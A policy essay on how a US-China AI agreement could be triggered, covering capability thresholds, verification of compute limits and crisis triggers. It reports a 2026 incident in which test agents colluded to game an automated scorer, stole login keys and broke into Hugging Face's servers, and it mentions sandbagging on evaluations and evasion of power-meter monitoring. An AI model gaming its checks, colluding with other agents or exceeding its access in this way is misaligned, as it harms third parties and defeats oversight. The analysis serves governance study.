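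One of OpenAI's own results is hard to interpret for this reason. The company set traps to see whether models would attack the systems around a test instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved or better at noticing traps, and the score alone doesn't show which. A trigger that relied on such tests could loosen limits because models had become better at passing them.

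A developer or government could also train a model to do badly on capability tests. OpenAI's framework suggests that testers who cannot rule out deliberate underperformance should assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. A company can apply that rule to itself, but between rivals it would let one side treat the other's model as over the threshold on suspicion alone. The agreement would therefore have to specify what evidence justifies the suspicion.

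### What happened when a company reached its own threshold

OpenAI's Astra shows how an existing threshold worked in practice. A model reaches "Critical", the company's highest rating, in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

The 2023 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed further development of a model only if its risk was "high" or lower after safeguards. Under the 2025 edition, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Those safeguards would have to reduce the risk sufficiently during development as well as after release.

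On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By 18 August, it had also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

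The threshold evidently had some effect. OpenAI tightened security, delayed work and added monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It also at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. It acted 25 days before the formal rating, when it only suspected that Astra had crossed the threshold. A treaty could copy this by imposing temporary duties as soon as testers cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold. This would also help close the gap in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

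The threshold's own effect is hard to separate from OpenAI's response to the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company links the two-week pause to that incident, which did not involve Astra. The accident embarrassed the company and may have had more effect than the written rule.

OpenAI also had not finished the rule by the time it was needed. In 2025, it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. Eleven days after announcing that Astra might have reached it, OpenAI still described the update as future work. Some development continued under stricter controls, and whether this complied with the promise to halt depends on when OpenAI had "specified" adequate safeguards. OpenAI itself made that judgement, assessed what Astra could do, and decided whether to release it, while standing to profit from the release.

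Other words in the definition would cause trouble in a treaty, because governments could argue about how many systems are "many" and which ones count as well protected. OpenAI based its finding on automated tests and on assessments by experts, who watched Astra break out of a browser's protections and take full control of a computer. That evidence is persuasive, but anyone who had not seen it would have to trust the people who had.

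OpenAI's framework also allows the company to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Governments would probably want a similar provision, but it would be dangerous between rivals because each might sincerely believe that the other had weakened its safeguards first.

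### What a rival government could see

China learned that Astra might have reached the Critical level because OpenAI announced it. No agreement required the company to say anything, and China could not have tested an unreleased model without espionage. An American government worried about an unreleased Chinese model would have the same problem.

A foreign tester using the public version of a model could show that it was over a threshold, but not that it was under one, because safeguards can hide some of what the model can do. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, and it did so 91.5% of the time in tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions. OpenAI's monitors can also interrupt a task, and for software developers who connect to the model directly the task then stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The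 published benchmark results came from a special form of access that ordinary customers do not have.

A threshold based on models that anyone can download would be easy to verify, because each government could run them on its own computers, remove the safeguards and repeat the other's tests. But it would trigger the next phase only after the dangerous model had spread, when no government could recall it.

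Parties that trust each other can arrange deeper access. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and let it read the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR did not change its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but it cautions that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Chinese government testers are unlikely to get better terms than an American nonprofit did.

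*International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that safety institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country. Each country would then have to accept the other's results. A government that expected the limits to hurt it could ask its institute to use an easier test or put in less effort, and the other side would see only the final score. No panel could settle a disputed result well without access to the model.

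Domestic law may produce some evidence for outsiders to check. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May that explains how its practices relate to a California transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. Documents like this can show that a company has changed its rules, but they do not let a foreign government repeat a test.

Compute thresholds are easier to observe, but outside monitoring can only partly verify them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* rates customs and financial records as the most feasible way to check compliance, followed by satellites and other remote sensing. These sources can show roughly how many chips a country has and where its large data centres are. A facility with 100,000 H100 chips, running at half speed for 100 days, could perform about 4.3 × 10^26 operations. A rival observing from outside could not tell whether the chips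 had carried out one large training run, thousands of small ones or ordinary work for customers.

Remote observation can show that a country with few chips is below a compute threshold. It cannot show this for the United States or China, because both have far more chips than they would need to exceed it. Verifying that they are below it requires inspectors or devices that record what the chips do. Verifying a capability threshold also requires access to the models, including unreleased ones.

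## Waiting until verification is ready

Governments that cannot yet verify compliance with a limit could still agree to it now and have it take effect once inspectors or monitoring devices are good enough. This appeals to rivals because neither has to hold back while the other might be cheating. But every verification method misses something, so a government that dislikes the limit can always claim that verification isn't ready.

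### What "ready" has to specify

In early 1963, American and Soviet negotiators disagreed about how much checking a ban on nuclear tests would need. The Soviets offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven, as War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. More inspections would have given more assurance, but also more chances to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not the results of technical calculations. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

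To avoid the same argument over AI, drafters can settle in advance which claim inspectors will check, how likely they must be to catch a violation, how soon they must catch it, and which secrets they may learn.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, gives examples of claims that inspectors might check: that a group of chips is only running finished models, that a model in use is the one that passed certain tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. These claims need different equipment, so verification could be ready for one and years away for another. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), also starts by turning broad goals into checkable claims. Their team includes Lu Chuanying, which suggests that some Chinese scholars would accept this approach.

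A claim that verification is ready should also specify where it applies. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate checks on declared computing from the search for undeclared computing. Inspectors could be very good at detecting cheating in declared data centres but not know what is happening elsewhere.

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on what a cheater stands to gain and lose. If a government would gain G from a successful violation and lose P if caught, it can expect to benefit from cheating unless the chance of detection is at least G/(G + P). If the gain and the penalty are equal, 50% is enough, but if the gain is nine times the penalty, inspectors have to catch 90% of violations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) instead consider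 how difficult verification makes cheating. They would like a forbidden training run to take, for example, more than 100 times as long as it otherwise would.

### A worked acceptance test

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two governments agree that a ban on undeclared training runs above 10^26 FLOP will start once their inspectors meet the following standard.

| Term | Standard |
|---|---|
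| Claim | No declared data centre is carrying out an undeclared run above 10^26 FLOP |
| Chance of detection | At least 90% of such runs |
| Time to detection | At least 40 days before the run would end |
| False alarms | At most 1% of visits to innocent sites |
| Secrets | Inspectors may report the number of chips and whether the site complies, and nothing else |

Inspectors visit each data centre every ten days, and each visit has a 25% chance of exposing a hidden run. If the visits are independent, the chance that at least one of n visits exposes it is 1 − 0.75^n.

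| Length of hidden run | Visits during the run | Caught before it ends | Caught with 40 days to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 10 | 94% | 82% |
| 50 days | 5 | 76% | 25% |

Governments need 40 days to confirm a finding and stop the run, so only the first six visits in a 100-day run are early enough. Counting all the visits would wrongly suggest that the system is ready. A cheater with twice as many chips could finish in 50 days, and then only the visit on day ten would help. To catch 90% of these shorter runs in time, inspectors would need about eight visits in the first ten days. At that rate, it would make as much sense to station inspectors at the site permanently or leave a meter running.

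The formula also assumes that a disguise that fools inspectors once may fail the next time. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, give a reason to doubt this. They simulated a meter that measures the power entering a data centre and detects the rhythm of training. Chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. When the operator did nothing to hide the training, five minutes of data were enough to detect at least 96% of runs, with false alarms in 1% of observations.

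The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. If each observation had an independent 27% chance of exposing the run, ten of them would catch about 96% of runs within an hour. The simulated meter caught only 44% in the first hour, partly because it required stronger evidence before raising an alarm. After a day, it had caught 87%. Nearly all the remaining runs would have gone undetected by this test however long the meter ran, because the disguise kept working.

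In small experiments, however, this disguise required 93% more computation to produce an equally good model. That is a deterrent, but far smaller than the hundredfold obstacle Scher and Thiergart have in mind. Kimpson and colleagues also had no measurements from a real facility, and they warn that some innocent work has a similar rhythm. A government could reasonably treat their results as a reason to hold a trial, but not as proof that meters are ready.

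A convincing trial would have to be fairly large. A *red team*, whose job is to defeat the system, would hide practice runs in working data centres without telling the inspectors where. The inspectors would have to find 29 out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of runs, because 0.9^29 is just under 5%. If the rules allowed one miss, they would have to find 45 out of 46. Showing that false alarms occur on fewer than 1% of visits would take about 300 visits to innocent sites with no false accusations.

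A team with a true detection rate of 98% would still fail the trial about 44% of the time by missing at least one of the 29 runs. The agreement should therefore allow a second trial but limit the total number, since a weak system would eventually pass by luck.

### What works now and what doesn't

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments could verify some agreements today, such as one to pool resources for a joint project. They think governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, including any limit on training. They expect these rules to become verifiable after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner.

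Even if work on the full verification system had started in July 2025, five years of development would not end until mid-2030. If the Automated Coder milestone comes when the AI Futures Project expects, a limit that takes effect only once that system is ready could easily come too late.

For AI-enabled weapons, the same report rates verifiability as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years. This kind of trigger would therefore suit the understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November poorly, since governments that waited to be bound until they could check each other's weapons might wait forever.

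Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term because they think physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Chips that securely report their own location are at least two years away. A secure processor attached to existing chips in a tamper-proof case might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Most of the other methods in the survey also need years of research.

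Harack and colleagues think some equipment outside the chips could be ready after as little as several months of focused work. One candidate is a network tap, which records the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes only a schematic design for one.

| Method | State of readiness | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Usable now, given access (Scher and Thiergart) | Chips at undeclared sites |
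| Whistleblower programmes | Usable now (Baker and colleagues) | A small and loyal team |
| Power meters | Tested in simulation (Kimpson and colleagues) | Disguised power use |
| Network taps | Designs and early pilots (Amodo) | Tampering, or connections that bypass the tap |
| New security features in chips | At least two years away (Scher and Thiergart) | Stolen keys or hidden backdoors |

Only the whistleblowers would help much in finding an undeclared data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the size below which searches for hidden facilities become unreliable. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 4.3 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is less than half the limit in the worked example, but 43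 times the cap of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty.

So the same satellites could be good enough for one limit but nearly useless for the other. A certificate of readiness should apply only to a stated compute threshold, and inspectors should have to pass the test again whenever members lower that threshold.

### Whether human inspectors are already enough

In August 2026, Choussat and Khoja argued in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the United States and China don't need new technology to verify a slowdown. They propose *whole-lab inspection*, in which each country sends inspectors to work inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of chip activity, but they could not change anything.

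These inspectors would have a lot of information to examine, because AI companies already keep detailed logs of their experiments and many record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most computing power and ask what each was for. They could also enforce rules that can't be checked by metering power use, such as a ban on letting AI agents design new models without supervision. There are precedents for such inspectors. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

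AI companies have accepted a domestic version of inspection. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators office space, badges, laptops and "ongoing, employee-like access", according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. But letting in an independent evaluator is much easier than letting in officials from a rival government.

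Most of what inspectors miss would be outside the sites they inspect. Choussat and Khoja would look for secret projects by requiring chip producers to hand over their sales records, then comparing the total with the chips that companies declare. That should work well for new chips, but it may be too late to trace some old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to particular companies, leaving 4.5 million untraced. Epoch used public sources, and governments with access to sales records could trace more, but they would need to account for nearly all of the rest to rule out a secret project.

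Small experiments would be even harder to find. According to Scher, researchers developed about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Whole-lab inspection might therefore be able to verify a limit on large training runs long before it could verify a worldwide ban on certain research.

Inspectors would also depend heavily on records that the company produces. With its government's help, a company could prepare a clean set of logs and do forbidden work under another name. Power meters outside the company's control would make this harder, since the logs would have to match the power use. This is a good reason to combine inspectors with simple devices, even if the devices could not verify a limit by themselves.

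The most serious objection is that inspections would expose AI companies' secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that spies, hackers and employees who change jobs already spread these secrets, so inspectors would learn little that a determined rival could not steal. This is fairly persuasive for training methods. But stealing takes time and often yields only some of the information, while inspectors would have a legal right to read nearly everything. An American government that values its lead in AI would probably be reluctant to allow that.

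Military and intelligence work is a bigger obstacle. War on the Rocks points out that one computing cluster may serve ordinary customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector who checked its training runs could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Choussat and Khoja note that American and Russian inspectors spent more than two decades counting each other's warheads. Unlike missile silos, however, AI data centres are not easy to tell apart from civilian buildings.

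Governments could move secret work to separate buildings and keep inspectors out of them. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment. But any site closed to inspectors would be an obvious place for a forbidden training run.

People who want privacy-preserving tools first are trying to avoid this choice. In one system that Harack and colleagues describe, equipment in a data centre produces a short code, or fingerprint, for the programs and data its chips use. The operator later sends the originals in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both governments helped to build and secure. Computers there check that the originals match the fingerprint and comply with the rules, and inspectors learn only the result.

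This would protect far more than whole-lab inspection does, but each government would have to trust the equipment, and nobody can fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports that China is already sceptical of Western verification technology, partly because American lawmakers suggested in 2025 that AI chips should allow tracking and remote shutdown. Even if each result is narrow, a long series of them might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and future AI systems could extract more from the stored data.

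Choussat and Khoja are probably right that inspectors could detect a large forbidden run at a declared company today, but their critics are right that neither government currently seems willing to provide the access. The dispute is therefore about the last term of the acceptance test, which is what secrets governments will let inspectors see. Two badly frightened governments might declare whole-lab inspection ready within weeks, while two calmer ones could wait years for a neutral data centre. If the agreement's only condition is "when verification is ready", each side can interpret that to suit itself.

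### Why the condition may stay unmet

Making a limit wait for verification can create a deadlock. Governments hesitate to accept a limit until someone shows it can be verified, but they have little reason to pay for verification until they have a limit in mind. This also holds back the companies that build verification tools. Some tools work for only one claim, so Amodo asks governments and AI companies to say which claims matter most.

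The American position already looks somewhat circular. Free Times reports that the US government considers verification tools too immature to support a treaty, though the article names no official. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* puts the annual budget of the government's main AI testing centre at $15 million, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. Testing models is different from verifying a treaty, but a centre with so little money is unlikely to run hundreds of trial inspections as well.

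A government can also keep the circle going on purpose, by refusing to lend data centres for trials or insisting on a detection rate that no system can reach. Progress in verification may also give it an excuse. War on the Rocks warns that better analysis helps inspectors infer secrets as well as find violations, so the same improvement could cause a system to pass the detection test and fail the secrecy test. Domestic opponents could then use any remaining doubt to demand more assurance.

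Nuclear history gives some grounds for hope. The United States started Project Vela, a research programme on detecting nuclear tests, in 1959, four years before the first test ban treaty. However, negotiations on a ban had begun in 1958, so the researchers knew what they had to detect, whereas AI researchers do not yet have such guidance.

### Getting verification ready sooner

Governments could pay for verification research before they agree on any limit. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US government speed up the development of verification technologies, though they are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. Their support shows that people can back the research without backing a limit.

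Pilots can start small. Amodo is building one that reruns parts of an AI workload on a rack of chips to check what the chips did. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test site where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The red team's independence matters because both companies would benefit from a finding that their tools work. Another pilot could use the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. A company could secretly plant a few practice violations and count how many the evaluators notice.

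A successful American pilot test might not convince China, so the two governments would eventually need joint trials. The best precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. The two countries had signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons in 1974. Waiting for agreement on stronger verification delayed its entry into force until 1990, but both countries had said they would respect the limit in the meantime.

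Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both trust. Joint trials on AI would still be a large step given current relations. In mid-November 2026, even the emergency mechanism for reporting AI incidents was not yet operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). But the governments planned to share ways of testing advanced models, which could lead to a small trial at a civilian data centre with no military customers.

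Governments could also introduce limits in stages, as each kind of check becomes usable. They might begin with a register of chips, which inspectors can check by counting. They could then limit very large training runs, and lower the compute threshold only when better tools pass the acceptance test. Choussat and Khoja similarly argue that human inspectors could support a slowdown for years while engineers develop less intrusive methods. However, the early limits would be fairly weak unless governments accepted intrusive inspections.

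An agreement can set dates for the work of preparing verification. A text signed in January 2027 might require both governments to choose the claim to be verified by April, offer two data centres each by July, start hidden trials by October and publish the results by March 2028. It would also have to specify who certifies the results and which rules apply if the trials keep failing. The milestones should require actions, such as opening a building to the red team, because a government cannot guarantee that the inspectors will pass the trials.

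## Using a crisis as the trigger

Drafters can't schedule an accident the way they can schedule a trial of inspectors. They can only decide in advance what a serious AI incident would oblige governments to do, and hope that both governments recognise one when it happens. Some people think only such an incident will ever produce limits. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that fatal mistakes by AI will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wants governments to work out how an AI error could start a war or make one worse before that happens, rather than wait for it.

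### Whether limits need a crisis

Some historical cases support this view. The Washington-Moscow hotline followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the first treaty on reporting nuclear accidents followed Chernobyl. But governments have also accepted limits without a disaster, as when they agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972. President Nixon had already given up the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it. The American and Chinese governments value advanced AI far more, so limits on AI probably depend more on a crisis than limits on biological weapons did.

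Even so, a crisis might not work as a trigger, partly because governments may not recognise it. In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that when a fire alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else knows there may be a fire, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no such signal for AI. For rival governments, the signal would have to be an event that each knows the other finds alarming.

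Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with the atomic bomb. The first nuclear test, Trinity, showed governments what the bomb could do. The briefing predicts no such moment for AI, because private companies develop it and improve it through frequent software updates, and because it affects many fields at once.

A crisis may also come too late, since the first indisputable incident might be irreversible, or it may speed up the AI race. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and five months later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. The test frightened Washington because it showed that a rival was catching up. An accident inside an American company is a different kind of scare, and the events of 2026 show how governments responded to one.

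### What happened at Hugging Face

Two detailed accounts describe the July break-in at Hugging Face. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

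On 8 July OpenAI started a round of tests called ExploitGym, which measure how well a model can exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and other models, including an unreleased research model trained to be very persistent. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, without access to the internet.

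Some agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and many of these agents began looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for each other in an internal store of software packages. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. One agent sent around 10% of all work assignments while it was active.

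The agents' written reasoning shows that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. They searched Hugging Face for records of other test runs. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face login keys that users had exposed publicly. The next day agents ran their own commands on the company's servers, and in less than 13 hours they went from having access in one place to having administrator-level access in several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

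Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. By the morning of 12 July many of the agents had reached the end of their runs, including the ones coordinating it, and activity fell. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about other activity led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found that their agents held the same login keys that Hugging Face had identified as stolen. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

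Earlier warning signs had not led anyone to stop the tests for long. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package store. They rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed signs. What is known about them comes largely from OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July.

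### How the incident could be explained away

In late July, before either full account appeared, Fortune (2026) offered the fairly reassuring interpretation that the AI had not known it was hacking and was just completing a task. A Hugging Face employee who studied the intrusion said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI stressed that the models had run without their normal safeguards and that the attack had not affected its customers' data.

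Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway to help the others cheat. About 7% of the transcripts they checked contained small falsified passages, but wherever agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the scorer rather than people. These findings on tampering are milder than early news reports, which said agents had falsified logs to conceal the break-in.

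These accounts are mostly compatible. The agents were trying to get a passing score, not to ruin a company, and they broke rules that they could describe. But a government that opposed limits would cite the first account, and one that favoured limits would cite the second. A trigger should therefore depend on what an AI system did, which can be checked in logs, and not on what it intended.

One of the three investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that it might be the last. That is possible, because more capable systems might hide their misbehaviour better. But METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Small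 warnings are apparently common, and people may get used to them.

### What followed and what did not

A good deal happened in the ten weeks after the attack, but only some of it happened because of the attack.

| Date (2026) | Event | Link to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 July | OpenAI blocks the tests, then stops all work with the research model | Direct |
| By 18 August | OpenAI halts one kind of training for two weeks | Direct, according to OpenAI |
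| By mid-September | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies sign a letter on pacing AI | Uncertain |
| 20 September | Washington proposes a system for notifying China of AI incidents | Likely, but talks were already planned |
| 25 September | Both governments agree to set up an incident channel | Likely, but the idea is older |

The company's own response is the clearest example of an incident triggering action. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in July. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), both companies paused training on new models and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards.

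In their letter, the employees ask for international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" and warn that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. The break-in may have persuaded some people to sign, but the letter's stated concern is the automation of AI research, which would have worried them anyway.

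The AI dialogue and the idea of an incident channel both predate the attack. The dialogue dates from the May summit. 최's *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that disagreements over scope and timing delayed it until September. In June, a month before the attack, Xiao and colleagues called for better communication about major AI incidents. The attack probably helped move the channel to the top of the agenda, though no official has publicly explained the decision.

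Neither country accepted a limit on training or on agents after the attack, and the two governments announced no joint study of it. As of 17 November, they had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In October, officials had hoped to have a basic framework for crises ready by the Shenzhen summit, but neither government has published one. On 16 November, the United States tightened its rules on Chinese access to AI chips, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports.

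Supporters of crisis triggers could reply that this crisis was too small, because nobody died, no public service failed, and one American company had attacked another. They may be right, and a blackout or a closed hospital might well have prompted a stronger response. But the attack involved a large number of agents, it was thoroughly documented, and the developer admitted fault, all of which should have made it persuasive. If governments act only after a much worse incident, there is less reason to expect that it will leave them time to respond.

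### How each government reads danger

Washington and Beijing also disagree about what the dangers of AI are, and have since their first official talks in Geneva in May 2024. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that American officials raised the misuse of AI by China and others, while the Chinese side objected to American "restrictions and pressure".

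In 2026 the US government's complaints were mostly about Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September three American agencies accused six of them of malicious distillation campaigns, which copy American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in AI development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Straits Times reported that in November, back from Shenzhen, he described Chinese models used in cyberattacks as "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American companies to keep their lead, which would make a dangerous Chinese model a reason to speed up.

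Around the start of September, China's state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as a statement of Beijing's terms for the talks. CCTV asked the United States to separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and to show that any rules bind its own companies before asking China to accept them. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, suspects that Chinese leaders think the greatest danger is an American laboratory rushing out a model it can't control. If so, they would see the Hugging Face attack as confirmation that American companies need restraint, but as little evidence that Chinese companies do.

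An incident that crossed the border could be much harder to interpret. Xiao Qian, one of the Tsinghua scholars, warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. The researcher Christopher LaRoche made the same point about the July attack, according to The Straits Times. He wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking. Such an incident could then lead to a confrontation instead of a negotiation.

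Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to start from CCTV's distinction and define together what counts as a genuine security threat from frontier AI, meaning one that would require them to slow development. The definition would start narrow and could grow later. American officials would open the session with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and answer Chinese questions about it. The think tank also wanted a "red phone" for urgent warnings and a working group on how to pace AI.

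This is the most useful published idea for a crisis trigger between these two countries, because they would define the crisis before it occurs. It would also partly answer Bessent, whose argument against a pause assumes that China would not join one. A shared definition would commit both sides to slow down in response to the same event, though each would still have to check that the other had done so. The think tank admits that a government can always find reasons to reject a definition. That could easily happen with the wording Bessent has proposed, which calls for notification of AI incidents "that could threaten national security". The National Security Agency was among the agencies that accused Chinese companies of distillation, so American officials might well count distillation as such an incident. Chinese officials might say the same of new chip controls.

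A narrower definition could list events that would alarm both governments no matter whose AI caused them. Kyle Chan's example of a hospital closed by an accidental cyberattack would qualify. So would any AI incident affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons, a possibility Melanie Sisson raised with VOA. The definition should also explicitly exclude issues such as distillation, chip sales and market share.

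### What Chernobyl produced

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident almost three days later, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It took effect a month later, and both the United States and China belong to it.

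The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The government concerned must notify potentially affected countries "forthwith", saying what happened, when and where. It must send further information as it becomes available, including the cause once it is known. Each member keeps a contact point open at all times. Governments may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

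After Chernobyl, negotiators could move quickly because much of the work already existed. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published non-binding guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in January 1985, and negotiators turned them into a treaty. This supports Milton Friedman's advice to have a plan ready, and suggests that a shared definition of an AI incident would be worth writing even if neither government would sign it today.

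But the treaty only required states to report accidents. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which is binding and covers nuclear power plants, came in 1994, eight years after the explosion. It relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports. If AI followed the same timetable after July 2026, safety rules would arrive in 2034, well after the AI Futures Project expects AI to reach its Automated Coder milestone. After a crisis, governments seem to become willing to warn each other fairly soon, but to take much longer to accept limits.

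The convention doesn't specify how much radiation matters for another country's safety, so the government of the country where the accident happened makes the first judgement. The International Nuclear Event Scale, introduced in 1990, partly filled this gap. It has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Ratings are based on harm to people and the environment, damage inside a plant, and failures of the safety systems, so even a near miss can get a rating.

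The scale has two limitations that matter for AI. It is meant to inform the public, and its manual warns against using it to decide on emergency measures. Ratings can also change a great deal. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7, the maximum, after a month. A trigger based only on the first rating would have missed one of the two worst nuclear accidents in history.

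### A draft incident trigger

The following draft combines the convention's wording with a simple severity scale. The numbers are illustrative.

- **Event.** An AI system enters, damages or takes control of computers or equipment without authorisation, whether by accident or on the instructions of a private group. Distillation, trade measures and government operations do not count.
- **Cross-border effect.** The event affected people or computers in the other country, or could have.
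- **Attribution.** A government gives notice even if it does not yet know the cause. A government whose country is under attack may ask whether the other's AI systems are involved and must get an answer within 48 hours.
- **Deadline.** The first notice is due 24 hours after the developer has evidence of an event at level 2 or above, and a fuller account within seven days.
- **Severity.** The event's level is the higher of its ratings for harm and for loss of control.

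| Level | Harm outside the developer | Loss of control | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
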